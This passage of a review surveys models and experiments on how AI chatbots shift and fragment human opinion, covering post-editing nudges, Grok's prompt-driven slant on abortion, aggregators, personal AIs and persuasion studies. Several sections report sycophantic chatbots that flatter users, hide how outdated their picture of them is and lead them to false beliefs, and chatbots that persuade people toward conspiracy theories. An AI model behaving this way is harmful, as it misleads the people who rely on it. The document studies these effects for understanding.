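The last term has the same effect as an extra friend who always holds the opinion n. The AI therefore acts like a fixed hub connected to everyone, even though nobody in the model talks to it directly. The model has no confidence bound, so the AI can influence people however far their opinions are from n.

Suppose everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, s is 0.9, the AI's neutral point is 0.8, and the population's average starts at 0.5. The edits in the first round raise the average opinion in people's posts by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.03. After reading them, people give a weight of 0.2 to their first opinion, 0.72 to their friends' actual opinions and 0.08 to the AI's neutral point. The new average is

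0.2 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.524

In the next round, people write from these slightly higher opinions, and the AI raises their posts again. The average rises to 0.541, then 0.554, and settles at about 0.586. Each round adds 72% as much as the round before, so the lasting shift is 0.024/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.086, almost three times the 0.03 nudge to each message.

For any values of g and s, the general result is

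lasting shift = one-time nudge × (1 − g) / (1 − s(1 − g))

This formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and has as much total influence on others as others have on them. The nudge grows only if s(1 − g) is greater than g. With a stubbornness of 0.5 in the example, the lasting shift would be about 0.027, slightly less than the original nudge. As stubbornness approaches zero, the average approaches the AI's neutral point of 0.8, however weak the edits are. Weaker edits only slow the process.

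To test less idealized conditions, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower ties. They replaced the straight-line formula with the shifts they had measured for Gemma 3 12B, and let only some users adopt the AI.

The average opinion on abortion became more favourable as more users adopted the AI. When 60% of users adopted it, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-time nudge, depending on how stubborn people were and how opinion was initially divided. The shift was largest when the two sides were nearly equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, the average opinion settled even though some individuals' opinions never did.

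The editing measurements come from real models, but the effect on readers is an assumption. The simulations treat each edited post as the writer's true opinion and have adopters use the AI for every post. Friends who know the writer or suspect AI editing might discount the change. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest a large study with real users to measure the effect on a platform.

A confidence bound would also change the results, because an edit could then alter who influences whom as well as shift the average opinion. Suppose c = 0.3 and a writer at 0.48 has one reader at 0.20 and another at 0.80. Without AI, the post can influence only the reader at 0.20. The AI from the worked example moves the post to 0.512, where it can influence only the reader at 0.80.

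### Instructions can change the direction

Platforms can set the direction of these nudges, even unintentionally. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this using the instructions X published for Grok's "Explain this post" feature. They had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, five times each, with three claims in every explanation. GPT-5.4 then classified the 1,170 claims.

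Grok's claims more often agreed with a post about abortion than opposed it, whichever side the post took, but they agreed more with posts that opposed abortion. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most agreed with it and only 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the estimated gap in agreement was 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

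Tsirtsis and colleagues then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Only one mattered, an instruction to give "truthful and based insights", challenging mainstream narratives if necessary. It widened the gap in agreement by about 20 points, and without it Grok showed no statistically significant bias in either agreement or opposition.

The audit covers only one topic and 78 posts, all originally from 2016, and it used Grok through xAI's API instead of the button on X. Still, it shows how much one sentence of instructions can change a system's position. The direction was also the opposite of what Tsirtsis and colleagues found for editing, where models generally moved posts in favour of abortion rights. A model of opinion dynamics can treat h or n as constant over a short period, but a company could change it for all users at once by rewriting a prompt.

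European Union law probably doesn't prevent this, according to Tsirtsis and colleagues. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act require large providers to assess systemic risks such as illegal content and disinformation, but a slanted edit or explanation can be legal and contain no false statements.

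## What happens when the busiest node learns from its users?

The hubs in the last section kept their positions unless a company changed them. A chatbot's position could also follow its users' opinions, because developers train models on text that people write and on their ratings of answers. In the simplest version, the chatbot is an aggregator, a node whose opinion is a weighted average of the population's opinions. Whether an aggregator brings people together depends on whether they heed it when its answer is far from their own view.

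### An AI that reports the average opinion

Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an aggregator to the HK model. In each round, the AI's answer is the plain average of everyone's opinions in the round before. If r is the weight that a person gives to the AI, then

new opinion = r × AI's answer + (1 − r) × average of opinions within c

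The simulations had 500 people, with random starting opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bound c was 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, all below the value of about 0.19 at which the ordinary model reaches agreement. The weight r ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, and each combination had five runs.

When everyone gave the AI some weight, however far its answer was from their own opinion, all 500 people ended up agreeing near 0.5, even when that weight was only 0.01. In each round, a person's new opinion combines the AI's answer, which is the same for everyone and has weight r, with a value between the lowest and highest opinions in the population. The gap between those extremes therefore shrinks by at least the fraction r. With r = 0.01 and c = 0.16, everyone is within range of everyone else after at most 183 rounds, and they all agree completely after the next one.

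Even an AI with a fixed position would produce agreement if everyone always gave it some weight, but people would converge on the AI's position. If the AI learns from its users, the agreement stays close to the population's average.

When people heeded the AI only if its answer lay within their bound, groups usually persisted. With c = 0.08, an answer of 0.5 reaches only people between 0.42 and 0.58, about 16% of the population at the start. At low AI weights and wide bounds, however, some runs ended in a single group. Rodrigo suggests that a weak pull moves people slowly enough for the groups to absorb others and merge. This fits the fixed-hub models, in which a more persuasive hub could pull intermediaries away from the people behind them. A bound of 0.16 is also not far below the usual threshold for agreement, so a slight pull may be enough to unite the groups. Five runs per setting are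 too few to show how often this happens.

The average of a divided population can be an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose c = 0.25, and half of the people are at 0.2 and half at 0.8. The AI's answer of 0.5 is 0.3 away from both camps, so it influences no one.

Now suppose 80% of people are at 0.2 and 20% are at 0.8. The AI's answer is 0.32, which is within range of the majority but not the minority. The majority moves up, which raises the AI's next answer, and the majority moves up again. With r = 0.1, the AI comes within the minority's range after about 35 rounds, and everyone then agrees near 0.55. If everyone had heeded the AI from the start, they would have agreed on 0.32. The minority gains influence because its opinions count toward the AI's answer even while it ignores the AI.

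Rodrigo also tested whether the AI helps people find a correct value, 0.8. When everyone had direct evidence of it, everyone reached it, but the AI could delay them. When people gave the evidence a weight of 0.01 and the AI a weight of 0.32, they first gathered around the AI's answer and then moved slowly toward 0.8. Once people agree with one another, an AI with that weight roughly halves their speed toward the correct value, because its answer repeats an earlier average.

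The AI was more useful when only 5% of people had evidence. Without the AI, people who gave their evidence a high weight moved toward the correct value without the others, as Hegselmann and Krause had warned. When everyone gave the AI enough weight, the whole population reached the correct value.

### Where people end up agreeing

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the DeGroot model of repeated weighted averaging to study an aggregator without a confidence bound. Each person starts with an independent and equally reliable estimate of an unknown quantity, and nobody receives further evidence.

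The AI averages people's opinions using training weights, which represent how much each person counts in its data. Its updating speed depends on ρ, the share of its previous output that it keeps at each step. A low ρ means fast updating. With r again as a person's reliance on the AI, the two rules are

AI's new output = ρ × previous output + (1 − ρ) × training-weighted average of opinions

person's new opinion = r × AI's output + (1 − r) × DeGroot average

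Under these assumptions, the AI is one more node in a DeGroot network, and the enlarged network still meets that model's conditions for consensus. People therefore always end up agreeing, so the model can show which estimate they settle on but can't test whether an AI divides them. Since all the original estimates are equally reliable, the best available answer is their plain average. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between that average and the final consensus the learning gap.

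Suppose there are only two people, Hana and Ivo. Hana gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.2 to Ivo's, while Ivo gives 0.6 to his own and 0.4 to Hana's. If Hana starts at 1 and Ivo at 0, the opinion they finally agree on equals Hana's share of the consensus. The efficient share is 0.5. Without AI, her share is 0.667, because Ivo gives her opinion twice the weight that she gives his.

An AI now joins them, with equal training weights and a reliance of 0.2. Its first output is 0.5, the average of the two original opinions. Meanwhile, Hana and Ivo have talked and moved to 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is now 0.6, so the AI's new data have already shifted towards Hana. An AI that keeps half of its past output moves to 0.55, while one that keeps nine tenths moves only to 0.51.

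| AI | Hana's share of the consensus | Weight of the AI's first output in the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | None |
| Keeps half of its past output | 0.605 | 29% |
| Keeps nine tenths | 0.549 | 67% |

When everyone relies on the AI equally, the last column equals r/(r + 1 − ρ), which follows from Acemoglu and colleagues' consensus formula. Slow updating helps in this example because it preserves an output based on the original, independent opinions.

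Slow updating would do harm if the AI's first output were biased. If the AI trained only on Hana's opinions, its first output would be 1. Her final share would be 0.790 if the AI kept half of its past output and 0.902 if it kept nine tenths. Both results are worse than having no AI, and the slower AI, which keeps nine tenths, is the worse of the two.

### Two communities and one AI

Acemoglu and colleagues then divide the population into a larger and a smaller community, or "islands", whose members mostly talk among themselves. Without AI, this separation gives the majority more influence than its share of the population. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and people are five times as likely to have a tie to someone in their own community as to someone in the other, the majority makes up 67% of the population but has 76% of the influence on the consensus. As the separation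 grows, its influence approaches 80%.

A developer could try to correct this by choosing the training weights, but probably wouldn't know exactly how separate the communities are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of weights reduces the learning gap across a range of separation and for every level of reliance. They prove that practically no choice does when ρ is below a threshold, meaning the AI updates fast, but that a range of choices does when ρ is above it.

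Fast updating makes a reliable improvement impossible, but it can still help in particular cases, as it did for Hana and Ivo. The proof also assumes that the range includes very separate communities. If one community is twice the size of the other, the range must include cases where people are more than 40 times as likely to have a tie within their own community as with the other. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient for the result but not necessary.

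In the same example, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight makes the consensus less accurate however fast the AI updates, and the loss of accuracy grows as the communities become more separate. The majority's influence can't exceed 80% without AI, so an AI trained this way always increases it.

Giving the minority most of the training weight can help, but when people rely little on the AI, it helps only if the communities are moderately separated. If the communities mix freely, there is little imbalance to correct and the AI overcorrects. If they hardly mix, the majority can't offset the AI's bias.

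Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with two local ones. Each community now has first-hand knowledge of a different topic, and each local aggregator trains only on the community that knows its topic. People also rely more on their own community's aggregator than outsiders do. The local aggregators improve learning on both topics however fast they update. Replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because it uses the same training weights for both topics and so can't favour the informed community on both.

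The advantage of local aggregators depends on knowing who is well informed. Rodrigo found little benefit from a similar design, in which the AI averaged only the opinions of people with evidence. That AI reached the correct value, but people ended up about as far from it as when the AI averaged everyone's opinions. One likely reason for the difference is that informed people in Rodrigo's model receive evidence in every round, so this evidence can also reach an AI that averages everyone's opinions.

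Local aggregators could also divide a population with a confidence bound. If two AIs train on the lower and upper halves of an evenly spread population, their first answers are 0.25 and 0.75. With c = 0.3, they could split people just as the fixed chatbots at 0.30 and 0.70 did. The DeGroot model excludes this outcome, so its results favor local aggregators for accuracy but don't show that they would preserve contact between communities.

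### Errors that return to the AI

In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) study how errors circulate when an AI retrains on what people believe. Their model tracks how far beliefs are from the truth but not in which direction, so two opposing camps that are equally wrong look the same as one camp, and the model doesn't measure fragmentation directly.

People in the model pass on errors, and sharing or algorithmic ranking can amplify them by a factor a. They also correct a fraction d of the errors in each round. A share μ of their information comes from the AI, and a regulator can filter out a fraction f of the AI's errors. The AI's own error is an average of its previous error and society's current error. Errors grow without limit if

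(1 − d) × [(1 − μ) × a + μ × (1 − f)] > 1

The speed of retraining doesn't appear in this condition. It affects how quickly errors grow or fade, but not which of the two happens.

Bos and Bosi conclude that when human communication alone would be stable, wider use of AI calls for more filtering, but their condition doesn't support this. Since the AI averages errors and never magnifies them, the left side of the condition can exceed 1 only if (1 − d) × a already exceeds 1, so errors would grow even without AI. In the stable case, their formula for the required filtering gives a negative number.

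For example, let d = 0.1 and a = 1.2. Without AI, errors grow by 8% a round. If people get 30% of their information from an unfiltered AI, the left side of the condition is 1.026, so errors still grow. At 50%, it is 0.99, so errors fade. More AI use helps here because it replaces human communication that amplifies errors.

In this model, an AI that never learns from its users can be worse than one that does. With d = 0.1, a = 1 and μ = 0.3, an AI with a constant error leaves society with a lasting average error 73% as large as its own. If the AI retrains, its error and society's both fade to zero, because people's corrections eventually reach it.

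The shape of the network affects whose errors have the most influence and how long errors last, but not whether errors grow. When a small core of people or platforms receives most of the attention, errors that begin there have the most long-run influence, so filtering at these central nodes reduces risk more than spreading the same effort evenly. When people mostly talk with others like themselves, local errors last longer and have more time to enter the AI's training data.

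### An AI that remembers its user

A personal assistant with memory learns from one user instead of the population. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with their own AI. Each AI holds a picture of its user's values and updates it at every step:

new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × user's current values

Here λ is the AI's learning rate. The AI's picture of the user is a running average of the user's past values, so the AI pulls the user back toward values they used to hold. People also move toward their friends' values and toward the values that best suit their circumstances, which change over time.

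The AI makes people slower to adapt. In the version with a single user and steadily changing circumstances, the user's lag, measured in steps, is

(A + λ)/(λ × L)

where A is the strength of the AI's pull and L is how quickly the person adapts alone. With the default values (A = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and L = 0.05), the user lags 40 steps behind, compared with 20 steps without AI. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24 steps. Fast learning therefore helps here, whereas fast updating makes a reliable improvement harder in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. A slow personal AI preserves old values that no longer suit its user, while a slow aggregator can preserve original information that would otherwise be lost.

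If circumstances stop changing, the AI eventually matches its user and stops influencing them. The final values then depend on people's friends and circumstances. When social influence is very strong, everyone reaches the same average, even if it suits nobody. For example, two groups whose best values are +1 and −1 both end up at 0. This result also depends on having no confidence bound, since with one the groups could stop influencing each other.

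In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues add a set of values chosen by the developer. This makes groups less distinct even when social ties are weak. A personal AI can thus be a separate node for each user and still pull all users toward the same values.

### Flattering chatbots among friends

A sycophantic AI can also keep people using it after its picture of them has become outdated. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, users become less likely to rely on the AI as the gap between their values and its picture of them grows, but sycophancy hides part of that gap. With the default settings and a gap of 0.5, the chance of use is 29% without sycophancy and 78% if sycophancy hides four fifths of the gap's effect.

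Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, model a network in which everyone has a chatbot that reinforces their existing beliefs. They describe earlier work on single users, including a model by Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot leads even an ideal reasoner to false beliefs. Gallacher extended this model so that the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as its user becomes more satisfied, which led the user to false beliefs faster.

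In the network version, people also move toward their friends' beliefs, but this doesn't necessarily protect them, because their friends have sycophantic chatbots too. In simulations of 1,000 people, the population stayed in a shared false belief, but it could escape when a few well-connected "teachers" ignored their friends and moved steadily toward the truth.

Ghosh and colleagues then ask how to use a limited budget, defined as the teachers' share of network ties multiplied by their speed. If the teachers start far enough into the false belief, a few fast teachers work better than many slow ones.

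This advice depends heavily on the model having no confidence bound. The teachers' beliefs keep moving at a constant speed, and their pull on other people grows with the distance between them. Under bounded confidence, a fast teacher would soon move out of range and lose all influence. Slower teachers could stay within range of the others, as slower hubs did in the models with fixed positions.

### AIs that learn from separate audiences

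Several chatbots could drift apart if each learned mainly from its own users. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested part of this process with real language models. They trained one copy of a model on simulated ratings from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy on simulated ratings from an audience with those shares reversed. They did this five times for each of three models, then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ strongly.

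The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may come from chance in training, but in all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more typical of Democrats. With gentler training, the Qwen copies differed from each other on only 3 to 4% of questions, as did the Mistral copies, so the effect depends greatly on how strongly a developer uses the ratings.

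Pooling the ratings nearly removed the difference between the copies. In a single run with a smaller Qwen model, they disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 4% when both learned from the whole population.

Learning can also make one model act as many nodes. Törnberg and colleagues trained a single copy each of Mistral and Qwen on ratings labeled with each user's party. Mistral learned to answer Democrats and Republicans differently on about 19 to 24% of questions, compared with only 3 to 4% for Qwen.

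Törnberg and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, which suggests that chatbots' audiences differ. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers. Seventy-one percent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four AIs. Users chose AIs partly by political fit, and each AI moved toward the average feedback from its own users. Small initial differences between the AIs could grow, and the AIs almost always kept their original left-to-right order. Pooling users' feedback or randomly reassigning it among the AIs largely prevented this growth. The differences grew only when users responded strongly enough to political fit and the AIs responded strongly enough to their users.

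This process doesn't need a confidence bound (a limit on how far apart two users' opinions can be before they stop influencing each other), because users sort themselves by choosing an AI. But the simulation tracks only the AIs' positions and audiences, not changes in users' opinions. Whether users would also lose contact with each other depends on how often they meet and on their confidence bound.

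### How much do deployed chatbots learn?

Users' views can reach a deployed chatbot through retraining, memory and live search, but only retraining changes the model for everyone. Törnberg and colleagues point out that companies disclose little about how they collect feedback and use it in updates. The real values of ρ and the training weights are therefore unknown.

Retraining is probably slow compared with conversation. If a company updates its chatbot every six months, a typical ChatGPT user would have about 260 to 340 conversations between updates, based on the earlier estimate of 10 to 13 a week. In the fixed-hub example, 22 conversations moved a user most of the way to the hub. It is therefore reasonable to treat the chatbot's position as fixed between updates, though learning matters more over several years.

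Retraining also doesn't simply average people's opinions. Ratings record which answers people like, and a small minority writes most public text online, so the training weights could be very unequal. Very active people would then have extra influence over what a population agrees on, which they don't have in the DW model.

Language models also add their own biases. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that connected models usually reach agreement when they discuss a topic, but the result depends little on their starting opinions and more on the topic and the model's biases. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that equations for such discussions need a bias term to make accurate predictions.

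Even a small built-in leaning can eventually outweigh what an AI learns from its users. Suppose the AI's answer is 90% the population's average opinion and 10% a fixed position, and everyone gives that answer a weight of 0.1. The average then moves 1% of the remaining distance toward the fixed position each round, and gets halfway there in 69 rounds. As with the AI that edits posts, people with no lasting attachment to their first opinions all end up at the fixed position.

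A chatbot can learn from its users faster through memory than through retraining, but what it remembers about someone normally affects only its answers to that person. Tomašev and colleagues' separate AIs are therefore a better model of memory than a shared aggregator is.

Live search lets a chatbot bring new opinions to many users without being retrained, because it can read pages published since its last update. These pages represent the people who publish, so someone who discusses politics only in private conversations with ChatGPT has no influence through this route.

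There is some evidence that feedback between people and chatbots already has measurable effects. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the variety of concepts in real conversations from WildChat fell around the release of new model versions. The paper describes this as partial support for the idea that such feedback narrows what people think about. But a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and for what, so the timing alone doesn't show that the model had learned from its users.

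## Do people stop listening when a chatbot's view is far from their own?

In most of the models so far, a very active chatbot divides people only because they ignore opinions far from their own. But Rodrigo's AI united everyone who listened to it regardless of how far its opinion was from theirs. Whether a real chatbot would divide people therefore depends largely on whether real people have a confidence bound.

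In the DW model, influence grows with distance up to c and then drops to zero. With c = 0.3 and m = 0.2, a person moves 0.04 toward an opinion 0.20 away and 0.058 toward one 0.29 away, but doesn't move toward one 0.31 away. Real people's bounds presumably vary, so average influence would decline gradually instead of dropping suddenly. Even then, the share of people who don't move should rise with distance.

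### Influence between people

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments at the University of Groningen that measured how opinion change depends on the distance between two people's opinions. In the first, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one issue and gave their own again. They repeated this with new people and issues, making 617 exchanges in all. In the second, 100 students exchanged opinions with live partners in 850 interactions. In just over half of these, the researchers tried to make participants dislike their partner, for instance by telling them that the partner had refused to cooperate in a game.

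The table shows the average movement toward the other person, calculated from the equations that Takács and colleagues fitted and converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers only interactions with no attempt to create dislike.

| Initial distance | DW model (c = 0.3, m = 0.2) | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
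| 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

People shifted their opinions most toward the views furthest from their own. Takács and colleagues conclude that a straight line describes the relationship well, as the DeGroot model assumes, although the second experiment gave some sign of a curve. The attempt to create dislike made almost no difference, but it was a weak test because it lowered liking by only about 4 points out of 100.

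The second experiment also allowed a direct check for a confidence bound. More than half of participants' opinions stayed exactly the same after they saw their partner's. The share was 75% among the quarter of pairs who already agreed most, and about 51% at both middle and large distances. This pattern fits a mixture of people who change their opinions and people who don't, but not a confidence bound, which would leave more opinions unchanged at large distances.

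Part of the slope might arise without any influence. People's answers vary a little from one time to the next, so someone whose first answer was unusually extreme will tend to give a less extreme one later. That often brings them closer to the other person, especially if the two started far apart.

The study also had fewer than 200 participants, all students at one university, who could assume that the other person was a fellow student. They knew nothing about that person's party or social group. Someone who hears a distant view from a known political opponent may react differently. Earlier persuasion research reviewed by Takács and colleagues suggested that influence can weaken once a message is too far from a person's own position.

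There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (Li, Luo and Porter, 2023) lists a few attempts to connect opinion models with questionnaires or social media data. Based on one of these, a questionnaire experiment, Chacoma and Zanette proposed a model in which people's confidence changes over time, but it isn't a bounded-confidence model. Social media data pose a further problem because people choose whom to follow. Two users with distant views may fail to influence each other only because they never see each other's posts.

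### Chatbots that argue against people's views

Experiments with chatbots have involved more people and larger disagreements. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 US adults in early 2025. Participants gave their positions on gun regulation, aid to Ukraine, energy policy and the budget deficit. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each participant's most extreme position, while a control group chatted with it about firefighters.

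Most participants started close to one end of the scale on the issue they discussed. Across the four issues, they started an average of about 4.1 points from the midpoint of an 11-point scale, or 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. A chatbot that argued for the midpoint or anything beyond it would therefore be outside a bound of 0.3 for a typical participant.

Participants who heard counterarguments nevertheless ended up less extreme than the control group. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations (d) for a bot that acknowledged the participant's views and asked questions, and 0.28 for a blunt one. That is roughly 0.3 points on the 11-point scale, or less than a tenth of the way to the midpoint. These figures pool both experiments, and in the first alone the groups didn't differ significantly. Hruschka and Appel measured opinions right after the chat, so their results don't show whether the change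 lasted.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a study from the German research institute ZEW, did find a lasting change. In the first of two experiments, 811 US adults rated their support for aid to Ukraine on a 7-point scale, then chatted with ChatGPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version of the bot tried to persuade them to choose the midpoint. The control version discussed the same topic but was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their view.

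The persuading bot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control bot did (d of about 0.42), or 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the same question in a survey that looked like an unrelated study, and the difference between the groups was still significant. Making the survey look unrelated makes it less likely that people were just giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

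Walter also found that most people at every starting position kept their original answer, but similar shares of those at the two ends moved three steps to the midpoint. They had started half the scale away from it, so a bound of 0.3 would have prevented that move. People with strongly pro-Ukraine views were more likely to moderate than others, which suggests that the topic and the arguments mattered as well as distance.

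The fact that most people's answers didn't change isn't good evidence of a bound either. When opinions run from 0 to 1, one step on a 7-point scale is 0.17, so a person whose opinion moved by 0.05 would probably tick the same box as before. The experiment also can't test distances of more than 0.5, because the bot always argued for the midpoint.

Walter's second experiment, with 838 people and a question about immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders and with a written list of arguments. The human persuaders held the opposing view and earned a $1 bonus if they succeeded. Walter estimates that polarization fell by roughly 10 percentage points in all three groups, compared with 20 in the first experiment. The three groups didn't differ significantly, though the change among people who talked with a human wasn't significant on its own.

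This experiment is weaker evidence of influence because everyone received some form of persuasion. Walter excluded people who started at the midpoint, so slightly inconsistent answers could have produced some movement toward the midpoint even without persuasion.

Walter's bots and Hruschka and Appel's gave reasons and facts, whereas a node in the DW model communicates only its position. In Walter's second experiment, people who said they had learned something new changed their views more, especially if they trusted the source. Someone might ignore an opinion far from their own but still respond to an unfamiliar fact, so a chatbot that only stated its position might have less effect.

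A chatbot's ability to approach a distant position in small steps, each within range, probably isn't the main explanation, because the written list couldn't adapt to its reader and did about as well. Among people who talked with the chatbot, those who heard more arguments tended to moderate their views less, though this could be because the bot kept arguing with people who resisted.

A firm believer in a conspiracy theory and a chatbot that rejects it start at nearly opposite ends of a belief scale. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in such theories. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports that a 2026 follow-up by Costello and colleagues found chatbots just as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at decreasing it. The influence therefore doesn't seem to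 depend on the chatbot being right.

### Does the bound attach to the source?

Instead of ignoring distant opinions, people may discount particular sources, whatever those sources say.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, a competing chatbot, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. The choice of chatbot could affect the answer, since the two agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other false.

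*@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 US participants. The chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' reactions split by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

A bound that depends only on opinions can't explain why Grok's name would matter. But a split by party would also appear if one side moved less than the other, so it doesn't mean that either side stopped listening.

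He and colleagues found this weaker kind of resistance in two experiments with 705 people. They built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each searched only news outlets on its own side and had instructions to reflect that side's outlook. Participants rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a bot about each one and then rated them again.

Both bots changed people's trust in headlines, even when participants saw the bot as politically opposed to them. The bot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines far from the participant's own views, where a politically distant bot raised trust less than a moderate one did. People also changed their ratings when the bot was wrong or inconclusive, so they weren't responding only to good evidence.

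A modeller could represent distrust of a source by lowering the compromise parameter m instead of adding a cutoff. If m falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a person needs about 14 conversations instead of 7 to move halfway to the chatbot's position, so distrust slows the chatbot's influence but doesn't prevent it. A lower m may describe factual questions better than political values, since the experiments by He and colleagues and by Renault and colleagues both concerned whether claims were true.

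General distrust of AI seems to matter less than one might expect. In Hruschka and Appel's second experiment, people's prior attitudes toward AI didn't significantly change how much the chatbot moderated their views.

### When people can leave

These experiments all share a weakness as tests of everyday influence, because the researchers had people talk to a chatbot. Hruschka and Appel required at least six messages, and He and colleagues at least one exchange per headline. In ordinary life, a person might never consult a chatbot with opposing views, or might leave after one irritating answer. These choices could divide people even if everyone would respond to a distant opinion if they heard it.

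Some evidence suggests that people would leave some of the chatbots that persuaded them. In Hruschka and Appel's study, counterarguments from a bot that listened and from a blunt one changed opinions about equally, but participants were far more willing to talk again with the bot that listened (d = 1.35). In Walter's first experiment, people trusted the persuading bot less than the one that validated them, and enjoyed the chat less. Given a choice between the two, many might have kept using the one that validated them.

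Choosing chatbots with similar views has the same effect as a confidence bound only if people almost never talk to distant ones. Suppose each conversation moves a person a tenth of the way toward the chatbot's opinion, whatever the distance. Ten conversations a month with a chatbot that starts 0.1 away would move them 0.065, and a single conversation with one that starts 0.6 away would move them 0.06. Rare contact with a distant source can therefore matter almost as much as frequent contact with a close one. With a confidence bound of 0.3, the distant chatbot would have no effect.

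People consult chatbots that may contradict them. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that asked whether a post was true or correct. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. If most people asked because they doubted the post, Grok's clear verdicts contradicted them about half the time. But doubt isn't always the motive. An AI model that Wack and Warren used to classify the requests labelled about a quarter of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

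People also screen out opposing views less completely with chatbots than with news outlets or friends. Most people use chatbots mainly for practical tasks, so they have a reason to keep using one whose politics they dislike. And a public reply from Grok reaches people who didn't ask for it, including the author of the disputed post.

But people may consult a chatbot and still ignore its answer. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT that correctly identified 90% of false headlines. Its author Matthew DeVerna told PsyPost that some people may have ignored accurate fact-checks of false headlines even after choosing to view them. The gap between their views and the chatbot's may not have been the reason, since people can also ignore a fact-check because they distrust AI or have already made up their minds.

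### Bounds that change with experience

If people become more or less open to a chatbot as they use it, one conversation reveals little about the long run. Li and colleagues extended the DW and HK models to include such changes. Each pair of nodes has its own bound, which starts at the same value for everyone and changes after every meeting:

if the distance is less than c, c becomes c + γ(1 − c)

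otherwise, c becomes δ × c

Here γ is the speed at which the bound widens after a successful meeting, and δ is the fraction of the bound that remains after a failed one. If γ is above 0 and δ is below 1, every bound approaches 0 or 1, so each pair ends up either fully closed or fully open to each other. Li and colleagues prove this for the HK version, and for the DW version with probability 1.

In Li and colleagues' simulations of the HK version, changing bounds usually led to fewer large groups than fixed bounds, but a network of 1,000 nodes could take up to 10,000 times as many rounds to reach its end state. Surprisingly, bounds that shrank faster after failed meetings also tended to reduce the number of groups. Li and colleagues suggest this is because nodes that quickly shut out some neighbours have fewer conflicting opinions to average.

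In the DW version, letting the bounds change did not reliably bring people together. Faster widening reduced the number of large groups on a complete network of 100 nodes, but on a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, there were at least as many groups as with fixed bounds.

Li and colleagues' rule can be applied to a chatbot that holds a fixed position of 0.50, although their models don't include one. In this example, the bound starts at 0.3, with m = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. Jana starts at 0.25, which is within range. After ten conversations she has moved to 0.41, and her bound with the chatbot has widened to 0.76. Karl starts at 0.15, which is just out of range. His position doesn't change, but his bound falls to 0.15 after the first conversation and to 0.075 after the second.

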